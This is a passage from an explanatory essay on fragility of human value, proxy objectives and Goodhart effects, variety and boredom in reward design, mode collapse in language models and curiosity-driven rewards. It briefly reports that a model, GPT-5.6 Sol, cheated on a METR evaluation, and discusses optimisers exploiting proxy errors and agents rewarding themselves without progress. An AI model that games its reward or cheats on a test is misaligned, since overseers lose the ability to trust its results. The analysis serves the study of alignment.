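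Carlsmith also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of slight difference. Each removes an entire value. In the household example, lowering the weight on heating from 0.5 to 0.4 is equivalent to losing 2% of the budget, while removing heating altogether does unlimited damage. Even a small edit to a long description of human values, such as deleting one line, can therefore change the function a lot. But examples of missing values don't establish the broader claim Yudkowsky sometimes makes, that if one had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly.

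Carlsmith worries that the argument would apply between humans too. Some people, including friends of his, would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of perfect experiences in a machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal future would be worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and would fill the universe with bliss if they could reshape it. Negative utilitarians have a lot in common with them but care only about reducing suffering, so they would empty it. The argument doesn't specify how small a difference has to be before it stops mattering. Taken to its limit, it implies that people can't trust the slightly different person they would become after reading a book.

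Carlsmith doesn't believe the argument's conclusion, and expects that a great many people would make a far better future than it predicts. One way to avoid the conclusion is to claim that people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is to accept that people can have somewhat different values without ruining each other's futures. That seems more plausible, but it weakens the case against AI systems, because one would then have to show that their values differ too much from ours.

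He adds that much of the danger depends on assuming a single agent with total control. People with different values live together partly because no one person gets to optimise everything. Several powerful AIs might check each other in the same way, but this would be little comfort if none of them cared about people.

### How small an error can be catastrophic

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks whether developers could rule out disaster by checking that U is close to V. It calls a proxy U catastrophic if increasingly powerful optimisation of U, by any method, lowers the expected value of V to its minimum.

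Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People score the four possible outcomes between 0 and 1:

| Outcome | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

U scores three of the four outcomes correctly, yet a system that maximises it crashes the trains. More generally, Cross and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic with only one wrong score. With twenty switches there are over a million outcomes, so U could match V on more than 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic. If people consider some outcomes perfect, U is catastrophic only if it scores all of those and at least one other incorrectly, so a world with many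 perfect outcomes is safer.

If outcomes vary continuously, checking is even less useful. The developers might draw outcomes at random and confirm that U and V nearly agree on almost all of them, but however strict they make this test, some catastrophic proxy passes it. One such proxy is V with a very thin spike added at V's worst point, high enough to become the new maximum. Random checks will almost never hit the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

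Including every value in U doesn't prevent the problem either. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that rise with every feature people care about but trade those features off differently than people would. Suppose an AI manages a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Better ingredients make customers happier but reduce the number of meals. A proxy can rise with both and still lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. The same can happen in the happiness and beauty example. If U is 20x + y, beauty counts, but its weight is so low that the system still reduces it to 0. If U is 3x + y, the system stops with happiness at about 3.91 and beauty at about 2.32, which gives a V of 6.23, not far below the best possible 6.64.

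Such proxies do guarantee that the system ends up in an efficient state, meaning one where nobody could have more of one feature without having less of another. The outcome can therefore be no worse than the worst efficient state. In the happiness and beauty example, V is at least 4.25 in every efficient state, so no proxy that counts both features can do worse than that. Cross and colleagues find that V can reach its absolute minimum only if the set of feasible states has a rather unnatural shape.

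These theorems all show that bad proxies exist, not that training finds them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy with the thin spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect that with a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. Calculating the chance of a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible function, which their model doesn't include. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The theorems are a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but they give no reason to think that a system which passes is probably dangerous.

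### Do language models already know what people value?

Much of the case for fragility assumes that people must write their values down and will forget some. Language models seem to undermine this assumption, because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people complain of boredom, grieve over betrayals and prefer real friends to flatterers. Current models can give the usual objections to the idea that a good future could consist of one experience repeated forever. If a model already contains a detailed picture of what people value, developers may only need to refer to it in the objective.

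One reply is that a system can know what people value without pursuing it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions and "reality hits back", whereas a system with the wrong utility function need not be wrong about anything. If it behaves well in all the situations its developers test, nothing corrects what it would do elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol may illustrate the difference between knowing and pursuing, since it cheated even though it could presumably have worked out that METR didn't want it to.

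The learned picture of human values may also be too inaccurate to maximise, even if it is accurate enough to answer questions. Gao and colleagues trained proxies on a larger model's choices, and these proxies still failed under enough optimisation.

The objection still removes the most common reason for expecting a whole value to be missing, which is that nobody thought to include it. A system could still give values the wrong weights, make errors in unfamiliar situations, or pursue something other than the values it can describe. These problems could be serious, but they don't follow from human values being complicated. Carlsmith's comparison with humans also applies here, since reality doesn't correct people's ultimate goals either, and people who reflect on their values may also end up in very different places. If that doesn't usually lead to disaster for humans, Yudkowsky's point about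 reality can't be enough on its own to show that learned values will lead to disaster.

### Changing the proxy along the way

So far U has stayed the same. People often revise their measures when they notice a problem, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine whether this would help.

A simpler idea is to forbid the system to change any omitted feature. If diversity and well-being can't change, any improvement in a suitable U is also an improvement in V. But this can rule out good changes along with bad ones. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being start at 7 and use up 98 of the 100 units. If they must stay there, revenue and quality can't both rise, and V remains at 16 when it could have reached 20. The rule is also hard to enforce, because nobody has managed to write down the long list of things the system must avoid affecting.

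The alternative is to let people replace U at regular intervals. To choose the next proxy, they look at each feature's sensitivity, which is roughly how much V rises for each extra unit of resources spent on that feature. Suppose that in the happiness and beauty example, happiness starts at 1 and beauty at 4, so V is 5. Spending a little more on happiness then raises V eight times as much as spending the same amount on beauty, so happiness is a good proxy for now. As happiness rises and beauty falls, the difference in sensitivity shrinks, and it disappears when both are at 3.32 and V is 6.64. People keep the whole gain if they stop the system there, but if they leave it running, V falls to 4.25, below where it started.

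Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made from the most sensitive features improves V for a while, and that people can make a series of such improvements by updating the proxy. This requires a system that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. A wasteful system might destroy a vast amount of beauty for a trivial gain in happiness, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. They also show that, under stronger assumptions, people can reach the highest possible V by including only the most and least sensitive features in the proxy U at each stage and keeping everything else fixed.

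Neth points out that to do this, people must be able to measure every feature, since any of them might need to go into the proxy at some stage. They must also know how sensitive V is to each feature, which means measuring V. But people use proxies because they can't measure these things. Using several proxies at once may help, though it doesn't protect a value that none of them captures.

Neth therefore suggests a less ambitious method. People pick the best proxy they can, let the system maximise it until things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy and try again. This may never reach the best state, and V could fall from the first step. However, people only need to know whether V is rising or falling, and they may sense this even when they can't quantify it.

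Even this can be difficult, because the harm may take years to appear, and by then stopping the system might not undo it. V can also fall for reasons unrelated to the system. If life in a town gets worse after a flood, people who respond by switching the system off may lose something that was helping them recover.

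## Why variety is not a sum over moments

The planner has six free evenings to fill and adds up the values of the activities it picks. Six concerts total 60, while two concerts, two dinners and two walks total 54, so it chooses a concert every night. It counts every concert as 10 because nobody asked the person how much a second concert would be worth after the first.

The planner's total is a separable objective, which means a sum of scores given to moments or parts independently of one another. Any such objective with fixed scores leads to repetition:

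1. The value of a stretch of time is the sum of the scores of its moments.
2. A moment's score depends only on what happens in that moment.
3. Any moment can fill any place in the sequence, at the same cost.
4. Some moment has the highest score, m.
5. So N moments total at most N × m, and they reach this total only if every one of them scores m.

If a sequence's value is the sum of its moments' scores, the best sequence of N moments is the highest-scoring moment repeated N times. If two moments tie for the highest score, a maximiser may alternate between them, but alternating doesn't raise the total.

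Yudkowsky applies this argument with a very large N when he imagines a mind that replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. He expects a typical maximiser to explore only until further search is no longer worthwhile, and then to keep exploiting the best thing it has found. One reply is that competing minds would need boredom because it keeps them learning. But this would protect variety only while learning gave them an advantage, so a mind with no rivals and nothing left to learn could still repeat itself.

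In ordinary life the third premise often fails. The orchestra plays only on Fridays, or tickets cost too much to buy every night, so even someone who maximises a plain sum spends some evenings on dinners and walks. This variety comes from scarcity, so a system powerful enough to remove the scarcity would also end the variety.

The second premise looks false too, because people get bored. One can keep the sum and allow for boredom by scoring each evening as the person experiences it, with the earlier evenings in mind. The sixth concert might then feel like a 2, and the planner would choose something else. But if the planner could erase each evening from the person's memory, it would get a higher total by doing that and repeating the concert. Every concert would feel like the first, and the total would return to 60.

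People who dislike repetition only because it feels dull lose nothing under this plan, but those who want a life with different things in it lose a great deal, and no sum of felt moments includes that loss. People do want to be rid of some of their boredom. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, mentions a music lover who is no longer moved by a favourite piece, and a wife who wishes she were as much in love as she used to be. He warns that people who removed some of their boredoms and kept the rest might end up doing the one thing they no longer tired of, over and over again.

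### Paying less for repeats

An obvious fix is to score repeats lower. The first concert gets its full score, the second gets half of that, the third gets a third, and so on, with the same rule for dinners and walks.

| Plan | Plain total | Total with repeats discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Six concerts | 60 | 24.5 |
| Four concerts, one dinner, one walk | 57 | 37.8 |
| Three concerts, two dinners, one walk | 56 | 39.8 |
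| Two of each | 54 | 40.5 |

No plan scores higher than 40.5, so the planner now chooses two of each. The rule is crude because it ignores the order of the evenings, so two concerts in a row count the same as two concerts five nights apart. But suppose it describes this person exactly, so that the discounted total is V.

The planner still needs a way to tell when two evenings are the same. Suppose it compares full descriptions, which include the colour of the seat. Six concerts, each in a seat of a different colour, then count as six different evenings, and each earns 10. The proxy U is 60 while V stays at 24.5, so the repair has not helped.

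A comparison that is too coarse also fails. If concerts, dinners and walks all count as "an evening out", every evening after the first is a repeat. Varying the plan doesn't reduce the discount, so the planner picks the highest-scoring activity for each evening, and the person again gets six concerts.

A good rule has to count two experiences as the same exactly when the person does. A different orchestra probably makes for a different evening and a different seat probably doesn't, but another person might hear no difference between two orchestras. So the hard part of stating the value of variety is now defining the measure of sameness. That measure is part of U, and the planner optimises against it too, looking for changes that count as differences and take no effort.

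### Measures of variety

Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare the diversity of habitats, and they and statisticians have developed several measures. The simplest is the number of kinds. Two concerts, two dinners and two walks score 3, but so do four concerts, one dinner and one walk, so a planner can satisfy this measure with one example of each activity. If more activities are available, the score is highest when all six evenings differ, even if three of them are unpleasant.

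Entropy also takes account of how evenly the kinds occur. The Shannon entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of evenings taken up by kind i. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) takes the exponential of this to get an "effective number" of kinds. Two of each gives 3, the plan with four concerts gives 2.4, and six concerts give 1. For a given list of kinds, equal shares always give the highest number, however much the person prefers one activity to another. Adding a kind can raise the effective number even if nobody wants it. In the plan with two of each, replacing one of the walks with an evening in a traffic jam raises the number from 3 to 3.8.

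Both measures treat any two kinds as equally different. Rao's quadratic entropy instead averages the dissimilarity between two items drawn at random, with replacement. Suppose a concert and a walk have a dissimilarity of 1, and dinner lies halfway between them, at 0.5 from each. A plan with two evenings of each kind scores 0.44, while a plan with three concerts and three walks scores 0.5, the highest possible value. The best-scoring plan has no dinners, because including something halfway between the other two lowers the average.

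The Vendi score counts effectively different items while allowing for partial similarity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) use it in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* It applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a table of similarities, and runs from 1 for identical items up to the number of items if they have nothing in common. If concerts in different seats are 90% similar, six of them score about 1.5, so the trick with the colours gains much less. But the score keeps growing as the planner adds concerts, and about 2,300 of them would score 3, the same as three activities with nothing in common. Rao's measure avoids this problem, since the average dissimilarity of these concerts can never exceed 0.1, but it leads the planner to drop the dinners.

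These measures can also rank the same data in opposite ways. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on twelve topics from language models. Time was the least varied topic by Rao's measure, applied to each model's own answers, but among the most varied by effective rank, which counts the directions in which the answers vary. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, so they were close together, but the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

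None of the four measures accounts for the quality of the items. A designer would have to assign weights to both variety and quality, and might give one too little weight, as the household did with heating.

### Wholes, parts and rewards for single steps

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. His best-known example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought very valuable even though the object and mere awareness each have little value on their own.

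Moore held that a part keeps its own value in every whole, and that the whole has a further value, positive or negative. By this accounting, six concerts are worth 60 for the evenings and −35.5 for the repetition, while two of each are worth 54 and −13.5. One could instead say that the later concerts are themselves worth less, as in the rule that discounts repeats. The two accounts give the same totals, so a maximiser would behave the same under both. Moore's principle is a good reason not to assume that V is a sum, but it doesn't supply a replacement. One can write any V as a sum plus a remainder, and the principle puts no limit on the remainder.

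Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards, often giving later ones less weight. The system gets a reward after each step, which depends only on the current state and the action taken. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward of this kind can capture certain tasks. One form of the problem appears with only two evenings, when the person wants one concert and one dinner and doesn't mind which comes first.

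1. Let M be the highest total that any plan can reach. Both "concert, then dinner" and "dinner, then concert" should reach it.
2. The rewards for these two plans together come to 2M.
3. The same four rewards also make up the two plans "concert, then concert" and "dinner, then dinner", so these also come to 2M together.
4. Neither can exceed M, so each equals M.

Any reward that makes both varied plans best therefore makes both repetitive plans just as good. This holds even if a concert earns a different reward on the first evening than on the second. A designer could get variety by rewarding concerts only on the first evening and dinners only on the second, but that would impose an order the person doesn't care about.

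Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a related result in 2023 for systems with several goals. If a planner gets one point towards one goal for each concert and one point towards another for each dinner, a single step-by-step reward can represent a weighted sum of the two totals. In general, it can't represent most other combinations, such as maximising the smaller total. Cross and colleagues cite this work as a challenge to an earlier claim that maximising a reward can fully describe what people prefer.

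The limit disappears if the state includes the history. The reward for a second concert can then be 5, because the state records the first one. But the system has many more states to learn about. Over six evenings with three choices each, it could face 364 different histories, counting the empty one at the start. Over thirty evenings, it could face about 100 trillion.

Recording only how often each activity has occurred cuts these numbers to 56 and 4,960. These counts are enough for the rule that discounts repeats, but they lose the order of the evenings, and the designer has to decide in advance which evenings count as the same. Alternatively, the system could receive no score until the last evening, then a single score for the whole plan. This can express any V, but it doesn't directly show which evening was the mistake.

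### Whether a repeated life counts for less

Wei Dai compares boredom with scope insensitivity, another case in which more of the same seems to count for less. Someone who would pay to see a film once wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to see it a hundred times, because they would get bored. The same person probably wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Yudkowsky regards scope insensitivity as an error to correct, but boredom as something to protect.

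Dai thinks anybody who treats the two cases differently needs a reason, though he doesn't claim that the cases are alike. An argument for counting every life equally should not also imply that every viewing of a film counts equally. For example, people feel good both when they save a stranger and when they watch a film, so the feeling can't be what makes the hundredth life matter as much as the first. He suggests that people value a film only for the feelings it gives them, whereas some people value strangers' lives apart from how saving them feels.

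The discount for repeats would be hard to accept if it applied to people. If two patients had lives that were alike in every respect that matters, the second would count for half, even though the second suffers as much as the first. A doctor with one dose of medicine would then have to give it to a third patient whose life was more unusual. This suggests discounting repetition within a life but not between lives.

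That restriction brings back the separable sum, now over lives instead of moments. A system that adds up lives would find the best single life, with plenty of variety in it, and give that life to everybody. Nobody living it would lack anything. People who still think such a world is poorer than ours must hold that variety can be good without being good for anyone in particular, which others will deny. If the lives are perfect copies, it is also unclear whether a second run of exactly the same experience counts as a second experience. If it doesn't, a copy adds nothing, but this is because of how minds are counted, not because the copy lacks variety.

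### Loss of variety in language models

Developers train language models partly on judgements of single answers or pairs of answers. A judge who compares two metaphors about time can pick the better one without knowing that the model has given it to a thousand other people. If this training works like the planner's sum, it should favour repetition.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested over 70 models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different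 models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble one another, because they share a topic and a format. In Jiang's own data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang's tests. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity would remain if they didn't. Schaeffer and colleagues also found little evidence that the metaphors form two groups. Among answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3%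 weaving, according to labels that another language model assigned.

Neither study compares the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers, but didn't use the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than those of the people they learned from.

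Jiang and colleagues also leave open what causes the repetition. Karouzos and colleagues looked for the cause in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions went through the same three training stages with different data. The "Think" version first learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other models, while "Instruct" learned from a wider range of sources. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

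| Change in variety, as a share of the original model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, before any training on preferences. Reinforcement learning alone, applied to the original model, kept 93% of the variety. Results differ for other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match. Preference training is therefore one cause among several, and its share depends on what the model learned earlier.

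The story-writing results of Karouzos and colleagues resemble the trick with the seat colours. By the Vendi score, the original model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, and the finished models' stories to about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Readers who see one story each are better off, and only someone who reads several would notice the loss of variety. In the Think version, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the stories were becoming more varied.

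### Why small preferences become large ones

Expected reward is a separable objective because it is the sum of each answer's reward weighted by that answer's probability. If the river metaphor gets a reward of 8.1 and the thief metaphor gets 8.0, always giving the river metaphor maximises expected reward, since mixing the two adds no reward for variety.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model does allow mixtures, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the proportions in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the original model gives two answers equally often, the best trained model gives them in the ratio exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.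 *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. In practice, though, nobody would ever see an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³.

Such small differences in reward may mean very little. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less well with the average rating among answers that people considered about equally good. Any scorer would show some of this drop, because correlations shrink when the items differ less. But a reward model still scores such answers, and maximising reward then makes an answer with an arbitrary lead of 0.1 nearly certain to be chosen.

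Raters may also favour typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters tended to consider the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which an untuned model gives a higher probability. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of this probability, training with the usual penalty, weighted by β, raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, among answers that are otherwise equally good. Suppose a model compares time to a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%, even if the raters don't dislike thieves or weavers.

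### Putting the variety back

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by how often the system produces it, much like the discount for repeated concerts. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard method settled on one of them, while the version with this change found all four.

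They argue that the standard method collapses even when rewards are equal, because it strengthens whichever outcome is already more common. But their own equation predicts this only when some worse outcome is also present. If all outcomes earn the same reward, the equation predicts no change, although random sampling could still make one outcome more common.

Under the repair, a system can end up choosing each outcome in proportion to its reward. The person with free evenings would then spend 37% of them on concerts, 33% on dinners and 30% on walks, which seems reasonable. But if there were also a hundred dull activities worth 1 each, the person would spend 79% of evenings on those. The method also requires a way to tell when two outcomes are the same. This is easy for positions on a grid, but for stories somebody has to supply the rule.

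An easier approach is to change the request. Instead of asking a model for one joke, Zhang and colleagues ask for five, with a probability for each. Across poems, stories and jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and, by their estimate, recovered about two-thirds of the original model's variety. Models seem better at describing a range of answers than at producing that range over repeated calls. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), when models were told to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option.

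Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore variety on their own. They tested this by suppressing the model's written reasoning, so their evidence doesn't rule out that a better-worded request could. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of variety based on embeddings more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas only rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the labelling model couldn't classify about four in ten of the new answers.

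## Why interest depends on who is interested

How interesting something is depends on the person and on what they have already experienced. A detective novel that grips a reader on Monday can bore them on Tuesday because they have already read it. Variety depends only on the plan, once there is a rule for which evenings count as the same. A plan of two concerts, two dinners and two walks is just as varied for somebody who loves music as for somebody who finds concerts boring.

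Something is interesting to people, as the word is used here, when they want to continue with it because they still have something to learn or master in it. Interest differs from pleasure. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) sets aside a hot bath on a cold day and a song that somebody loves because it recalls a first kiss, since their appeal doesn't come from learning. Interest also differs from attention. A car alarm, for example, can hold people's attention without interesting them.

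The planner's score of 10 for a concert is therefore incomplete. A score for interest must depend on the activity, the person and the person's history, which grows every evening.

### Yudkowsky's account of boredom

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. The boredom he means doesn't apply to all repetition. People breathe the same way for decades without wanting to stop, and a scientist who got bored of changing beliefs in response to evidence would be making a mistake.

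Yudkowsky's solution is to look for novelty at a middle level. Processes below that level, such as breathing and cell division, have too few possible forms to vary much, and other activities depend on them. Reasoning and a person's basic values are above it, and they stay the same while leaving room for an immense number of different thoughts and actions. An activity at the middle level is novel if it contains something learnable that the person's earlier insights don't cover. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because the positions differ. It then gains a view of its own code and sees the same routines running in every game. If it judged novelty by those routines, it would never enjoy chess again.

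The account improves on a bare measure of sameness because it explains why a concert heard from a seat of another colour is still the same concert. The listener learns nothing about music from the new seat. But the listener does learn what the seat looks like. To exclude this, we have to add that what is learned must be worth learning, and the account has no test for that.

Several readers objected in the comments that many people happily repeat what they like. One pointed to people who keep winning in the same way year after year, and who want new cars and promotions for status, not for anything they might learn. Another compared players who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with players who need each new Final Fantasy, and thought it would be a waste to give the first group ever more complex games. Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that a devoted player notices finer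 details, and that playing with friends adds the complexity of other people. This may often be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any repeated pleasure to some unnoticed lesson. Another reader remarked that if rewatching a film counts as novelty, the word no longer has its usual meaning.

Some commenters proposed a simpler rule: people don't tire of what they do as a means to something else. Super Mario players don't mind pressing the jump button constantly, because jumping helps them advance through the game. The rule explains why people don't tire of breathing or reasoning, without referring to levels, but it fails for an assembly line worker who needs the wages and is still bored.

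Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and that the emotion people have now probably works differently, so the happy Mario Kart player is not a counterexample to his account. But a planner that applied his account to everybody would take something away from people who like familiar things. Novelty can therefore be at most one part of V, with a weight that differs between people.

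### Rewarding surprise

Since about 1990, researchers have tried to compute interest, mainly to make programs explore when other rewards are rare. The simplest formula uses prediction error. A program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and the observation:

reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a reward of this kind in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and gave them no points for playing well. One version still collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern of the wall harder to predict, so the agent learned to keep hitting bricks. It also learned to stay alive, because losing returned it to the opening position, which it could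 predict well. The researchers suggest the method works because game designers are good at arranging surprises in a useful order. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play.

The formula fails when the surprise is random. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can watch a television showing white noise forever, because the noise is impossible to predict. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: the program has seen too few similar examples, the world is random, the program lacks information or is too simple, or its training has failed to find a good predictor. The formula adds all four together, although only the first is a reason to look again.

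One fix counts prediction errors only in features of the world that the agent's actions can affect, which excludes an ordinary television. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers defeated this fix by giving the agent a remote control. The noise then depended on the agent's actions, so it counted again. Burda and colleagues make the general point that an agent can reward itself without making any progress if it is the source of the randomness.

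### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's remedy, which dates from 1991, is to reward improvement in the predictions. His 2008 version uses data compression. An observer who finds a pattern in some data can store the data in fewer bits, as somebody who knows the law of gravity can describe many falling apples briefly. If B is the simplicity of the data D for an observer O at time t, which rises as O needs fewer bits, then interest I is the rate at which B rises:

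I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Suppose a listener plays three recordings four times each. The numbers, invented for illustration, show how many bits the listener needs for each recording at each hearing.

| Recording | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total reward for surprise | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
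| New song | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 400 | 2,450 | 600 |

The noise scores higher than the song if surprise is rewarded, but lower if progress is rewarded. The reward for progress on the song falls from 400 to 150 to 50 bits as the listener gets to know it, which looks much like boredom.

Under the formula, how interesting something is depends on the observer as well as the thing itself. Schmidhuber notes that listeners who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than others do, presumably because they can hear the structure. The digits of π are a more extreme case. A short program generates every digit, but a simple statistical learner can never predict the next digit better than chance, so for that learner π is as dull as white noise.

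Measuring progress is also expensive, because in principle one has to test the improved predictor on everything it has seen so far. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, found a shortcut. Take one past observation and add up every improvement in the error on it, from the first encounter to the end of training. All the intermediate errors cancel, leaving the first error minus the last. If future improvements count as much as present ones, the reward for an observation can therefore be:

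reward = current error − error that will remain after training

Nobody knows the second term in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it during training. For white noise the two terms are nearly equal and the reward is close to zero. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, this method trained a more accurate predictor in less time than rewards for surprise, for rarely visited places or for errors in imitating a fixed random network. The grid world is deliberately minimal, so the result is only weak evidence about richer settings.

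As Bhaskara and Wang point out, the remaining error includes whatever this particular predictor can never learn. That is sensible for a machine with limited capacity, but when a planner chooses on behalf of a person, the critic would have to estimate what the person can learn, and a person's errors are much harder to observe than a program's. The critic also learns from the error left just after each update, so it may mistake a subject with a slow start for noise. The planner could then stop choosing opera for someone who needs ten evenings of it before it makes sense.

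### Asking a language model what is interesting

Measuring interest by learning progress also counts too many tasks as interesting. A robot could forever keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly new patterns and make real progress on each one. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use this example in *OMNI* and conclude that no hand-written formula captures which tasks are worth learning. They instead ask a language model, because it has learned from the many things people have written about what interests and bores them.

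OMNI gives each task a weight according to how fast the agent's success rate on it is changing. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and has it pick which others people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 1,023 impossibly hard ones and 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen in which the language model invents the tasks. The table shows the typical number of tasks an agent learned.

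| How OMNI or its rivals choose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The model's judgement clearly helped. In Crafter, however, the researchers had decided beforehand that the boring tasks were repeats of the interesting ones with a different number. In further tests they used combinations and synonyms instead. The results show that a language model can recognise a trivial variation, but they don't show whether it can tell what would interest a given person. In the kitchen, the rival methods drew on random tasks that were mostly too hard, so part of OMNI's lead there comes from proposing feasible tasks.

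The model is also asked what humans typically find interesting. Its input includes the list of tasks the agent has mastered, but nothing about the agent's tastes. This does no harm when the agent has no tastes, but a planner using the same method would fill the person's six free evenings with whatever people in general enjoy.

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their method. They write that if somebody trained a task generator to produce tasks that the language model rates as interesting, the model's ratings might become unreliable, much as reward models do under heavy optimisation. They suggest correcting the model with new human ratings. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a check: a language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive before accepting it. This makes repeated tasks less likely to be accepted, but the final decision still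 depends on a model, and a strong enough search could find tasks that it wrongly accepts.

### Engagement, and changing the person

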